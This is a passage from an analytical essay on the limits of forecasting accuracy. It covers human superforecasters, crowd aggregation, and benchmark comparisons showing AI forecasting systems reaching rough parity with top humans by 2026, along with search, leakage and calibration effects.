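With the estimated values for untrained individuals, the formula gives an expected Brier score of 0.24. Removing all their noise and bias, without giving them new information, would cut the score by nearly half, to 0.13, which is about what the formula gives for superforecasters. Removing all of the superforecasters' noise and bias would lower their score only to 0.10, a reduction of less than a quarter.

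The real scores were lower than the model's, at 0.19 for untrained individuals and 0.08 for superforecasters, so the model's figures are a better guide to proportions than to absolute accuracy. They also describe individual forecasts. Averaging the forecasts of a team of superforecasters would already remove some of the noise, so the team would have less to gain.

Information has no such nearby limit. The model's scale runs from 0 (knowing nothing about the outcome) to 1 (omniscience). Untrained individuals were at 0.32 and superforecasters at 0.60. Nobody can reach 1, because some relevant evidence doesn't exist until after the forecast, but the highest achievable level is unknown. Satopää and colleagues treat the superforecasters' results as a rough guide to what humans can achieve in this kind of contest, which leaves open whether anything could do better.

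However, more information can be hard to find. In remarks quoted by Kokotajlo, Tetlock said that the project beat a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified material by 25 or 30%, and that superforecasters beat the project's own public market by about the same margin. If so, the two markets were about equally accurate, and the classified material seems to have added little. This is weak evidence, because the analysts may have traded less or had less reason to care about their scores, but it counts against the idea that one more good source would have greatly improved the forecasts.

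### Adding more people to the crowd

A bigger crowd is an obvious way to reduce noise. Suppose everyone's errors are the same typical size and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. Averaging n people's forecasts then leaves this fraction of the original squared error:

r + (1 − r)/n

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.3, averaging 10 people removes 63% of the squared error, averaging 100 removes 69%, and averaging 1,000 removes just under 70%. The remaining 30% is error that everyone shares, perhaps because they read the same newspapers, and adding more people won't remove it. The 0.3 is only an illustration, but the gains level off in the same way with any positive correlation.

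This fits the tournament data on averaging. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues applied the same model to different ways of combining forecasts. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and drew more information from the crowd, so they could improve accuracy further after averaging had reduced the noise.

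A larger pool also gives organisers more people to choose from. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise anyone with enough resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that will resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. But returns diminish here too. If skill follows a bell curve, the best of 100 people will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, the best of 10,000 about 3.9 and the best of a million about 4.9. This supports the AI Futures Project's argument that a larger population would produce a better champion, but suggests the improvement would be slow. Finding that champion would also take very many questions, because luck would put many weaker forecasters near the top.

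### Polls against prediction markets

The project also tested whether people forecast better by trading or by stating probabilities. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons. The researchers randomly assigned some people to prediction markets and others to "prediction polls", in which they gave probabilities and received Brier scores.

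The market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the polls. But Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that polled teams did best when the researchers combined their forecasts using a statistical algorithm. Tetlock pointed out that in theory markets should always win, because they are supposed to be the most efficient way to pool what a crowd knows.

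Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* that combining market prices with traders' stated beliefs gave significantly better forecasts than the prices alone. Some of the error in these markets could therefore be removed without any new facts about the world, with a better way of collecting what traders already believed. The result may not hold in markets with far more money at stake.

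### Has human accuracy risen since 2015?

In 2015 Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues suggested that the accuracy of superforecasters "may be just the beginning of those surprises", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. It is hard to say whether they were right, because there seems to be no good published series that follows comparable people on comparable questions from 2015 to 2026, though Good Judgment and Metaculus still score human forecasters.

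A chart of yearly averages wouldn't be enough to show whether forecasters had improved. According to Chang and colleagues, untrained individuals in the tournament averaged 0.21, 0.195, 0.17 and 0.19 over the four years, after halving. Experience had no measurable benefit, so most of the variation probably came from the questions, though someone who saw only the first three scores might have concluded that people were steadily improving. The gap between the best and worst years was 0.04, larger than the benefit of training in any single year.

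Comparing different tournaments is even riskier. The Metaculus Pros' recent Brier score of about 0.12 is worse than the 0.095 that superforecasters averaged in the middle weeks of their questions in 2012–13. But the two groups answered different questions, at different lengths of time before the outcome, so the gap doesn't show that the best human forecasters have got worse. Similarly, Samotsvety's first places in 2020 and 2021 show that a small team could beat its rivals of the time, but not that it would have beaten the superforecasters of 2013.

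A fair test would compare superforecasters with a baseline whose skill stayed the same while the questions changed. Organisers could recruit untrained newcomers every year and measure how far ahead of them the superforecasters finish, but a newcomer in 2026 can ask a chatbot for help, so newcomers are no longer a constant baseline. An unchanging AI model, such as the one Metaculus uses to set the zero point of its scale, might work better. But its training data grow more out of date each year, so human forecasters could seem to improve even if their skill had not changed.

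### What the remaining errors looked like

Without a long series of data, the best evidence about a limit is the mistakes that good forecasters were still making when the tournament ended. Some of these mistakes look unavoidable. One question asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly how often such confrontations had happened before, and lowered their forecasts as weeks passed without one. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with broken glass. Mellers and colleagues report that trained teams scored 0.72 on this question after halving, worse than the 0.66 of untrained individuals. The teams' low forecasts may still have been reasonable.

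Other mistakes came from a lack of attention. When ordinary forecasters said they were 100% certain, they were right only about 70% of the time soon after a question opened and about 90% of the time near its close. The researchers blamed the difference on people failing to update their forecasts. Most volunteers already spent several hours a week on the tournament, and some spent more than ten, so they could keep revisiting only a limited number of questions.

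Even the superforecasters made errors that they could probably have avoided. In the last ten days or so before a question closed, they became more biased than ordinary trained teams, underestimating the chance of change. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the contest encouraged this. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance but says 0.5% will get a slightly better score whenever it doesn't happen, which is nearly always. A rare surprise will badly hurt their score, but a person who cares most about coming first may take that risk, while someone who only wants a good average score has no reason to.

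The tournament doesn't show that human accuracy had reached the limit set by how predictable events are. Its best forecasters still showed some noise and bias, and many of the others lacked the time to keep their forecasts up to date. There is stronger evidence that the methods were reaching diminishing returns. Training, teamwork, selection and averaging got much of their benefit from reducing noise, and superforecasters had far less of it left to remove than beginners did. Improving much further would have required more information, or better use of it. In 2014 Mellers and colleagues wrote that "no one knows how much further improvement is possible", and human forecasters' results since then have not settled the question.

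## Whether AI has passed the best human forecasters

Human track records can't show how far people are from the limit of forecasting accuracy, but an AI that clearly beat the best human forecasters would prove that they had room to improve. ForecastBench and Metaculus' FutureEval have compared AI systems with top human forecasters since 2024. The humans led both comparisons at first, but by the summer of 2026 neither had a clear leader.

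### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks ForecastBench releases questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training. Half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people are already forecasting them. One asked whether US health authorities would report 10,000 or more cases of H5 bird flu before January 2026. The rest are dataset questions, which software writes by filling in templates with figures from sources such as Yahoo! Finance, Wikipedia and ACLED, a database of conflicts and protests. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its average for the previous year. The two types count equally toward the overall score.

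For the first test, in mid-2024, Karger and colleagues collected forecasts on the same 200 questions from superforecasters, members of the public with little or no forecasting experience, and 17 language models. The superforecasters' median forecast was more accurate than the best model's forecasts, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand if the two were equally accurate. The best models were only about as accurate as the public's median forecast, even when given news articles and crowd forecasts.

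As of July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute had not surveyed superforecasters again, so newer models have answered entirely different questions from them. To compare them anyway, ForecastBench relies on its difficulty adjustment. On market questions, it uses the market's own Brier score as the measure of difficulty. On dataset questions, its statistical model treats each score as a sum:

score = forecaster's usual error + question's difficulty + luck

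Models that answered both old and new questions connect the superforecasters' scores to those of newer models. Suppose an old model scored 0.14 on the 2024 questions and the superforecasters scored 0.10, where lower scores are better. On later questions, the old model scores 0.10 and a new model scores 0.08. The superforecasters beat the old model by 0.04 and the new model beats it by 0.02, so the method puts the superforecasters 0.02 ahead of the new model, even though the new model has the lower raw score.

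This works only if a gap of the same size means the same thing on different sets of questions. If the later questions were easier, for example, every gap on them would tend to shrink, and the comparison would understate how much the new model improved on the old one.

### From a clear human lead to a tie

By October 2025 superforecasters had a modest lead over the best AI model. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compared with always answering 50%, superforecasters eliminated 68% of the error and GPT-4.5 eliminated 60%. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131, and the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year.

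The institute then let outside teams enter systems that used any tools. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that in January 2026 an early version of xAI's Grok 4.20 and a system from Cassi AI were joint second, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. In April the superforecasters were still well ahead on market questions, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

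The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the gap had nearly closed by July. The best AI, Cassi's system, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this unfavourable to the AI about 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, so they might be level with the superforecasters or somewhat behind. A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equal, because too little data can also produce one.

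Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. The best AI had trailed them by 0.02 on those questions in April, and the institute had estimated the previous October that AI was improving by 0.015 a year on such questions, so the gap closed faster than expected. Some of the gain is probably luck, and some may come from better use of the market prices that entrants receive with the questions.

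AI had already caught up on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only those questions. The institute still judged the overall results to be more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

### When people expected parity

Before updating ForecastBench in October 2025, the institute had two public predictions to test. The election forecaster Nate Silver had said AI would match top human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one to two years. The table compares these predictions with later estimates.

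| Source | Date of prediction | What it predicted | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Silver | 2025 | AI matches top forecasters | 10 to 15 years later |
| Tyler Cowen | 2025 | AI matches top forecasters | 1 to 2 years later |
| Institute's trend line | October 2025 | Parity on ForecastBench | November 2026 (December 2025 to January 2028) |
| Institute's trend line | January 2026 | Parity on ForecastBench | November 2026 (January 2026 to November 2027) |
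| Superforecasters (median) | February 2026 | AI beats the ForecastBench superforecasters | 2028 |
| Experts (median) | February 2026 | The same | 2030 |
| Public (median) | February 2026 | The same | 2033 |
| Alexander | July 2026 | Best AI matches the Metaculus Pros | About six months later |

The trend line did well, as July's tie came four months before its central estimate and comfortably within its range. Oddly, in October 2025 the institute expected parity on market questions by March 2026 and on dataset questions by June 2026, but overall parity only in November. This was probably because different models were leading on the two kinds of question, and overall parity requires one system to be good at both.

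The February figures come from a survey by the same institute, described in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. They are not directly comparable with the trend line, because the survey asked when AI would beat the superforecasters, and a tie doesn't count. The superforecasters' estimate of 2028 could still be right. But people who followed forecasting closely expected AI to succeed sooner than the public did, and so far AI has progressed faster than nearly all the estimates implied.

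In July, Alexander made a rough estimate on Astral Codex Ten. He put the best AI at about 31 on Metaculus' scale and the Pros at 36, with models gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the best AI would match the Pros around January 2027, but he also reported that several people in the field thought AI was further along.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, has made the sharpest criticism of ForecastBench. It sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, so it has a commercial interest in superforecasters staying ahead of AI. Most of its factual points are correct, though, and the institute concedes several of them.

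In *Not So Fast*, published in July 2026, Good Judgment objects that the comparison uses human forecasts from 2024 while the AI systems keep improving. The institute lists the same problem among its caveats and accepts that its extrapolation grows less reliable over time. But using the older forecasts has one advantage, because the superforecasters of 2024 can't have had help from the AI systems of 2026.

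Good Judgment also argues that the snapshot understates superforecasters' accuracy, because they worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. About eight people answered each question, whereas the company says it normally uses at least 16, who discuss their reasoning and revise their forecasts as news comes in. The extra people would probably matter little. If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier illustration, going from 8 people to 16 reduces the squared error of their average forecast by only about 11%. Teamwork might help more, but in the IARPA tournament nearly half of its benefit came from reducing noise, which taking a median also does.

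A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post made the opposite complaint, that it was unfair to compare one model with the median of a crowd. That was reasonable when the leading AI was a single GPT-4.5 forecast. It is less reasonable now, because Cassi's system combines forecasts from several models and Grok's entry averaged eight.

The mix of questions is a more serious problem. Computers are good at searching long records and calculating how often something has happened, and many dataset questions mostly require this. Good Judgment points out that some market questions are similar. One asked whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo, and another whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Developers also know which databases the questions come from and can prepare for them, while the superforecasters were seeing them for the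 first time. The institute agrees that dataset questions may favour AI, which is why it gave so much weight to Cassi's result on market questions. A tie on ForecastBench therefore doesn't show that AI has caught up on wars and coups, where there is little data to look up.

Superforecasters in the February survey warned that with many AI entries, one could beat them by luck. One wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Suppose 20 systems are all slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each has a 5% chance of finishing ahead through luck. If their luck is independent, the chance that at least one finishes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) counts 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench by August 2026.

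There is some evidence of this kind of luck. Good Judgment reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March, but only one did by mid-April, after more questions had resolved. The institute says its own checks found early rankings to be fairly stable. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. That would take a lot of luck, but less than it seems, because the entries answer many of the same questions and some share an underlying model, so luck that helps one probably helps the others.

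Good Judgment suspects that the top systems get much of their accuracy from market prices. GPT-4.5 certainly did in 2025, when its forecasts on market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt and 26 out of 122 were exact copies. Cassi's system makes its own forecast first, but an AI reviews any forecast that differs a lot from the market's. Copying a good price is a sensible way to be accurate, but a system that does it will level off at the market's accuracy, however good the underlying model becomes.

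The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions that forecasters answer with a range of numbers rather than a yes-or-no probability. No results seem to have come out by early December. Good Judgment fears the new round will repeat the faults of the old one, and would prefer an open contest in which people and AI systems update their forecasts on questions that real decision-makers have asked.

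### FutureEval's direct comparison

In July Good Judgment also cited Metaculus's quarterly contests, saying that the Pros were beating AI "by a large margin" in every one. That was true of the results then available. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), published in September, reported a new season's results in which the large margin had disappeared.

FutureEval avoids several of ForecastBench's problems. Ten Pros and the competing AI systems, which Metaculus calls bots, answer the same questions at about the same time. The Pros have three days for each question and can read each other's forecasts and comments. Bots can't see the Pros' forecasts, so they can't copy them. Metaculus picks the ten bots for its team by their results on questions that the Pros don't answer. Luck on those questions doesn't carry over to the shared ones, so entering many bots doesn't give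 the bot team an unfair advantage.

Metaculus compares the teams' median forecasts on yes-or-no questions and measures the gap in the same logarithmic points as its peer scores. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column of the table converts each average score into the probability that the bots would have put on the actual outcome if the Pros had put 50% on it.

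| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 44.7% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 45.7% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 41.9% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | 49.9% |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The interval in the table is reconstructed from the reported p-value of 0.935, which is so high that the gap could easily be luck.

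For the first year, the bots showed no sign of catching up. The Pros' lead was largest in Q2 2025, when it was also most statistically significant (p = 0.00001). The series has no comparison for fall 2025, but by spring 2026 the lead had nearly disappeared.

In the spring, the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the 99 questions, but the average scores were closer than that suggests because the bots won by larger margins when they won. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, the Pros would have won that many less than 1% of the time. The pattern suggests that the two teams were making different kinds of mistakes. Winning more questions doesn't make the Pros more accurate, because a forecaster who is slightly too confident will win most questions by a little and lose a few by a lot.

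In the spring, the bots did worse than the Pros on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02), but better on numeric questions (3.47). Only nine questions were multiple-choice and 27 were numeric, so these differences could easily be luck.

Individually, the Pros still did better than the bots. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In the summer only four did, but Pros still took six of the top ten places. Only the best bots are near the Pros' level. When Metaculus combined all 274 of the summer's bots into one team, the team scored −12.08.

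### The Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, a more public contest, people and bots compete each season on about 50 questions, such as who would win Nepal's election. Humans came first and second in the spring of 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. An AI won the Cup for the first time that summer.

The summer contest had looked close. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of two humans with 621 and 588, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. When Alexander looked in July, Metaculus users had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning this contest, but a 95% chance of winning at least one Cup before 2030. One surprise doesn't show that the 15% forecast was wrong.

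First place in the Cup is weak evidence of skill, because fifty questions are too few to separate good forecasters and the winner is usually both good and lucky. Only two humans and two bots from the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer, and a Preseen bot had dropped to about 40th. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, calls such results closer to exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. A year earlier he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but the 2026 results changed his mind.

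AI systems have been near the top of other contests for a while. The best bot in a contest run by Astral Codex Ten finished ninth out of 2,975 entrants, most of them human, according to the blog's *Open Thread 419*. The fall Cup, which runs until 1 January 2027, will be the first chance to see whether an AI can win twice.

### How many questions a small lead needs

These contests are good at detecting large leads and poor at detecting small ones. If two forecasters' scores on a question typically differ by an amount s, the uncertainty in their average difference over n questions is s/√n. By convention, a lead counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 times that uncertainty. For an 80% chance of passing that test, the true lead has to be larger still, at about 2.8 times the uncertainty. Solving for the number of questions needed to detect a lead of d gives

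n = (2.8 × s ÷ d)²

A reasonable value for s is 0.1 Brier points. If one forecaster says 55% and the other says 45%, their Brier scores differ by exactly 0.1, and the outcome determines only which forecaster scores better.

| True lead (Brier points) | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | About 200 |
| 0.01 | About 800 |
| 0.005 | About 3,100 |
| 0.002 | About 19,600 |

The original ForecastBench panel answered 200 questions. Even if superforecasters and the latest AI systems had both answered those questions, the test could have reliably detected only a lead of at least about 0.02, the size of the human lead in October 2025. In football, betting markets beat a simple formula by about 0.01. If AI now leads the best humans by about 0.01, as Reeves's "slightly superhuman" forecasters might, 200 questions would be too few to detect it.

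FutureEval has a similar problem. Its confidence interval for the spring implies the two teams' scores typically differed by about 18 points on a question. With 99 questions, the contest could reliably detect only a lead of about 5 points or more. If the Pros' true lead was 1.25 points, detecting it would take about 1,700 questions, or more than five years of contests at three a year. These figures assume the questions are unrelated, so the real numbers are probably higher.

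Very large leads are much easier to detect. Alexander guessed that Samotsvety might be 15 points ahead of the Pros on Metaculus' scale. If the AI team led the Pros by that much, a single season of FutureEval would probably show it. So far, the spring and summer 2026 results make a lead of that size very unlikely.

### Whether the curve is flattening

If AI stayed level with the best humans for years while the underlying models kept improving, that would be evidence of a plateau. The results so far cover too short a period to show one.

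The bots' progress against the Pros may have slowed, but the evidence is weak. Between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 the bots gained about 19 points on the Pros, or roughly 2 points a month. At that pace they would have led by about 7 points in the summer, but they tied. However, Q2 2025 was the bots' worst season, so measuring from it makes their later improvement look unusually fast. Measured from Q3 2024, they gained only about half a point a month, which would have put them about 1 point ahead in the summer. The difference between that and a tie could easily be luck. Wilson found that the change between spring and summer was far too small to be significant (p = 0.784), so the data fit a plateau, steady improvement or even a slight decline.

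Because these tests are so imprecise, an AI can appear tied with the best human forecasters for a long time even while it improves at a steady rate. At the rate the institute measured in 2025, 0.016 Brier points a year, an AI would take two and a half years to go from 0.02 behind the superforecasters to 0.02 ahead. A test with 200 questions would show a tie for much of that time.

Bots also showed little apparent improvement over FutureEval's first four seasons, in 2024 and 2025, and remained well below the human level. They almost caught up in the next comparison, so a run of flat results doesn't necessarily mean that bots have reached a ceiling.

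Human forecasters' use of AI could make accuracy seem to have plateaued when it hasn't. De Neufville says top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If the Pros do this too, better models will make both teams more accurate, and the gap between them could stay near zero. Only a comparison with an unchanging model would then show the improvement.

The disagreements between the two teams suggest that at least one of them still has removable error. For any two forecasts f₁ and f₂, the Brier score of their average is lower than the average of their two Brier scores by exactly

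(f₁ − f₂)²/4

If two forecasters are equally accurate overall but give different probabilities, averaging their forecasts will beat both. The typical gap between the teams in spring 2026 was 18 points, the same as when one team puts 60% on the actual outcome and the other puts 50%. Averaging two forecasts that far apart improves the Brier score by 0.0025. That is a tiny gain, and some of the 18 points came from numeric questions, where the formula doesn't apply directly. But it is only the minimum possible improvement, because it leaves out any mistakes the Pros and the bots share, which can't be measured by comparing the two teams.

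## What has made AI forecasters better, and which gains run out

How much more AI forecasters can improve depends partly on how they caught up with the best humans. Their progress will soon slow if it came mostly from averaging out random errors and correcting calibration, but it could continue for much longer if it came mostly from finding more evidence and understanding it better.

The underlying language model mattered most at first. In Metaculus's early bot contests, some simple bots that did little more than ask a leading model for a forecast finished in the top five. Leading models have gained about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale. On ForecastBench, Bastani and colleagues compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, with the early version of Grok 4.20 that xAI ran a year later. The Brier score improved from 0.117 to 0.102. Some of that gain may have come from xAI's set-up,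 which let the model search the web and averaged eight forecasts. To measure the model's contribution separately, researchers have to add or remove one part of the system at a time.

### Inside the AIA Forecaster

The most detailed test of this kind comes from the investment firm Bridgewater. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025, describes a system that matched superforecasters on past questions. It works in four stages:

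1. Ten copies of a language model, normally OpenAI's o3, research the question separately. Each one chooses its own searches, reads the results and searches again before giving a probability.
2. A supervising model reads all ten lines of reasoning and looks for disagreements, such as two different figures for how often an event has happened. It then searches for facts that would settle them.
3. The supervisor proposes a new probability and rates its confidence in the change. The system uses the new figure only if that confidence is high. Otherwise it keeps the average of the ten.
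4. A formula moves the result away from 50%, because language models tend to be too cautious.

The table gives scores on ForecastBench questions from 2024.

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Without search | 0.1230 |
| With search, one forecast | 0.1182 |
| With search, average of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| With the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Complete system | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.1110 |

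The AI's lead of 0.0034 over the superforecasters could easily be luck (p = 0.15). The system was slightly behind until the formula adjusted its forecasts in the last stage. To check whether the comparison was fair, Alur and colleagues applied the same kind of adjustment to the superforecasters' forecasts. The AI stayed ahead even with the strength of adjustment that gave the superforecasters their best score.

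The supervisor's contribution is less certain. It improved on the simple average by 0.0015, but in a separate comparison, applying the calibration formula directly to the simple average improved its score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, matching the complete system. Simpler supervisors made forecasts worse. One that had to pick the best of the ten forecasts scored 0.1191, and one that considered all ten without searching scored 0.1168, partly because it gave outliers too much weight. Kevin Murphy, who wrote *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tried a version of Bridgewater's approach in preliminary tests and found it less accurate than a simple average.

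Bridgewater's researchers also tested different models in the same pipeline, without the supervisor, on questions from large prediction markets. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.124, while its later model GPT-5 did worse, at 0.141. The researchers used o3 by default, so the pipeline may have suited it better, but the result shows that a newer model is not always a better forecaster.

### What search adds

Search produced the largest gain in the Bridgewater tests, lowering the score from 0.1230 to 0.1140, but the gain depended heavily on how the model searched. With the weaker of two search services and a fixed set of queries, the score was 0.1217, hardly better than without search. This may explain why earlier studies, including the original ForecastBench paper, found no benefit from giving models the news. Letting the model follow up on what it had read helped with both services.

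A market price can partly replace search because it reflects news that traders have already read. On 76 market questions, a model with neither the price nor search scored 0.116. Adding only the price lowered the score to 0.103, adding only search lowered it to 0.085, and adding both lowered it to 0.075.

On a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better). A blend of about one-third AI forecast and two-thirds market price scored 0.106, better than either alone. The AI's forecasts therefore contained information that the price did not reflect, or had different errors.

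The researchers also ran the system on markets that were still open in August 2025. On the 64 that closed by 26 August, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. Without search, it did much worse than if it had always answered 50%, so it must often have been confidently wrong. All of these markets closed within days of the forecasts, when the latest news often nearly settles a question. Search would probably help less with events a year away.

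### How answers leak into tests on past questions

Apart from those live markets, Bridgewater tested its system on events that had already happened. This is much faster than waiting for new outcomes, but the researchers have to hide everything that happened after the forecast date from the system. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways this can fail.

Testing a model only on questions that have already resolved can give away some of the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a model on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was no. In one widely used set of past questions, at least 3.8% had resolved early in this way, and in another at least 10% were trivial for the same reason.

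Search engines can leak later information into tests on past events, even when results are restricted by date. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the winner of a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. When they searched for "wuhan" and allowed only results from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, probably because the search engine ranked pages by what became important later. A model's training data can also include events after its official cutoff. GPT-4o responded that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023, but gave the correct date when told that its knowledge extended to that month, though it might have inferred the date from earlier reports.

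El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested Google's date filter on 393 Metaculus questions. For 41% of them, at least one search result still directly revealed the answer. They then gave a model different sets of pages for 93 of these questions. With pages that strongly hinted at or revealed the answer, it scored 0.108 (lower is better). With clean pages it scored 0.242, about the same as with no pages. Leaks alone could therefore make a forecaster with almost no skill look like a superforecaster.

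Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of their search results leaked later information. Removing every response flagged by an AI checker changed the score by only 0.0002, but the checker had missed 9 of the 25 leaks that people found in a sample. Leakage also varies by model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b seemed to beat all the others on the market questions until the researchers discovered that 17% of its searches had leaked, affecting 57% of the questions.

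*OracleProto* (2026) reports that 1.37% of search results contained later facts (leaks) even after filtering. If a system reads 50 results per question and leaks occur independently, it has about a 50% chance of seeing at least one leak. The effect on scores should be smaller than that suggests, because most leaks won't reveal the answer and they probably cluster on certain questions. Still, Bridgewater's tie with superforecasters was only suggestive evidence in November 2025, when humans led on ForecastBench's live questions. The live results of summer 2026 are much stronger evidence.

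### Why adding similar models stops helping

Averaging ten forecasts improved the score by 0.0042 in the Bridgewater tests, and on another set of questions most of the benefit came from the first five. The formula given earlier for human crowds, r + (1 − r)/n, explains why additional forecasts help less and less. It gives the error variance of the average as a fraction of a single forecast's, for n forecasts whose errors have correlation r. Of this total, 1/n comes from the forecasts' own variances and r(n − 1)/n from the errors they share. The table shows the total for different values of r and n.

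| Error correlation r | 3 forecasts | 7 forecasts | 20 forecasts | Unlimited forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 67% | 57% | 53% | 50% |
| 0.77 | 85% | 80% | 78% | 77% |
| 0.94 | 96% | 95% | 94% | 94% |

If r is 0.94, an unlimited number of forecasts is worth hardly more than one.

The middle row uses a real measurement from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The 0.77 overstates how many mistakes the models share, because Spiro measured errors against what happened rather than against the true probabilities. Two forecasters who knew every true probability would both be 30 points off when a 70% event occurred, so their errors would have a correlation of 1 even though neither had made a mistake.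 But the models did share some real faults, since all three overestimated the chance that events would happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points.

Combining forecasts may help less as models improve. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that more capable models make more similar errors. It also describes an experiment in which taking the median of 30 attempts at a rough numerical estimate helped weak models a lot and the strongest not at all. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), combining American COVID-19 forecasts improved on a simple baseline by 34%, but the improvement would have been 97% if the forecasts had been unbiased and their errors independent.

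Combining models that disagree works better than adding more similar ones. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among five models, using 113 Metaculus questions. The best mix took two forecasts from a model they had trained themselves and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok was the third most accurate model on its own, yet removing it lowered the score most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing Gemini or GPT-5 lowered the score by less than 0.1 because each could substitute for the other. The researchers chose the best mix using the same questions they scored it on, so the reported gains are probably too high.

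### Correcting calibration

Bridgewater's calibration formula raises the odds to the power √3, about 1.73. This moves forecasts away from 50% slightly less than the squaring described for the Good Judgment Project's crowd forecasts. A forecast of 70% becomes 81%, and one of 60% becomes 67%. The formula improved the score of the average of ten forecasts by 0.0064, a larger gain than averaging had produced.

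Recalibration gives a one-time gain, and newer models already seem to need less correction. Metaculus found that recalibrating bots' yes-or-no forecasts from early 2025 improved their Brier scores by 0.016. Bastani and colleagues report that by January 2026 Cassi had no calibration step because it found current models broadly well calibrated. Murphy saw small gains from recalibrating Kimi K2.5 but no clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

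### Whether a scaffold is still worth nine months

In spring 2026 Metaculus estimated that a good scaffold improved a bot's score about as much as nine months of model progress. In its fall 2025 contest, the top five bots had beaten a plain bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Models were gaining 0.9 points a month, so the middle of that range, 8 points, equals about nine months of progress, and the ends equal about six and twelve months.

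The nine-month estimate may be a little high, because the top five bots in any contest are partly lucky. But Metaculus's plain bots already have access to news and average several forecasts, so the estimate covers only what a scaffold adds beyond that.

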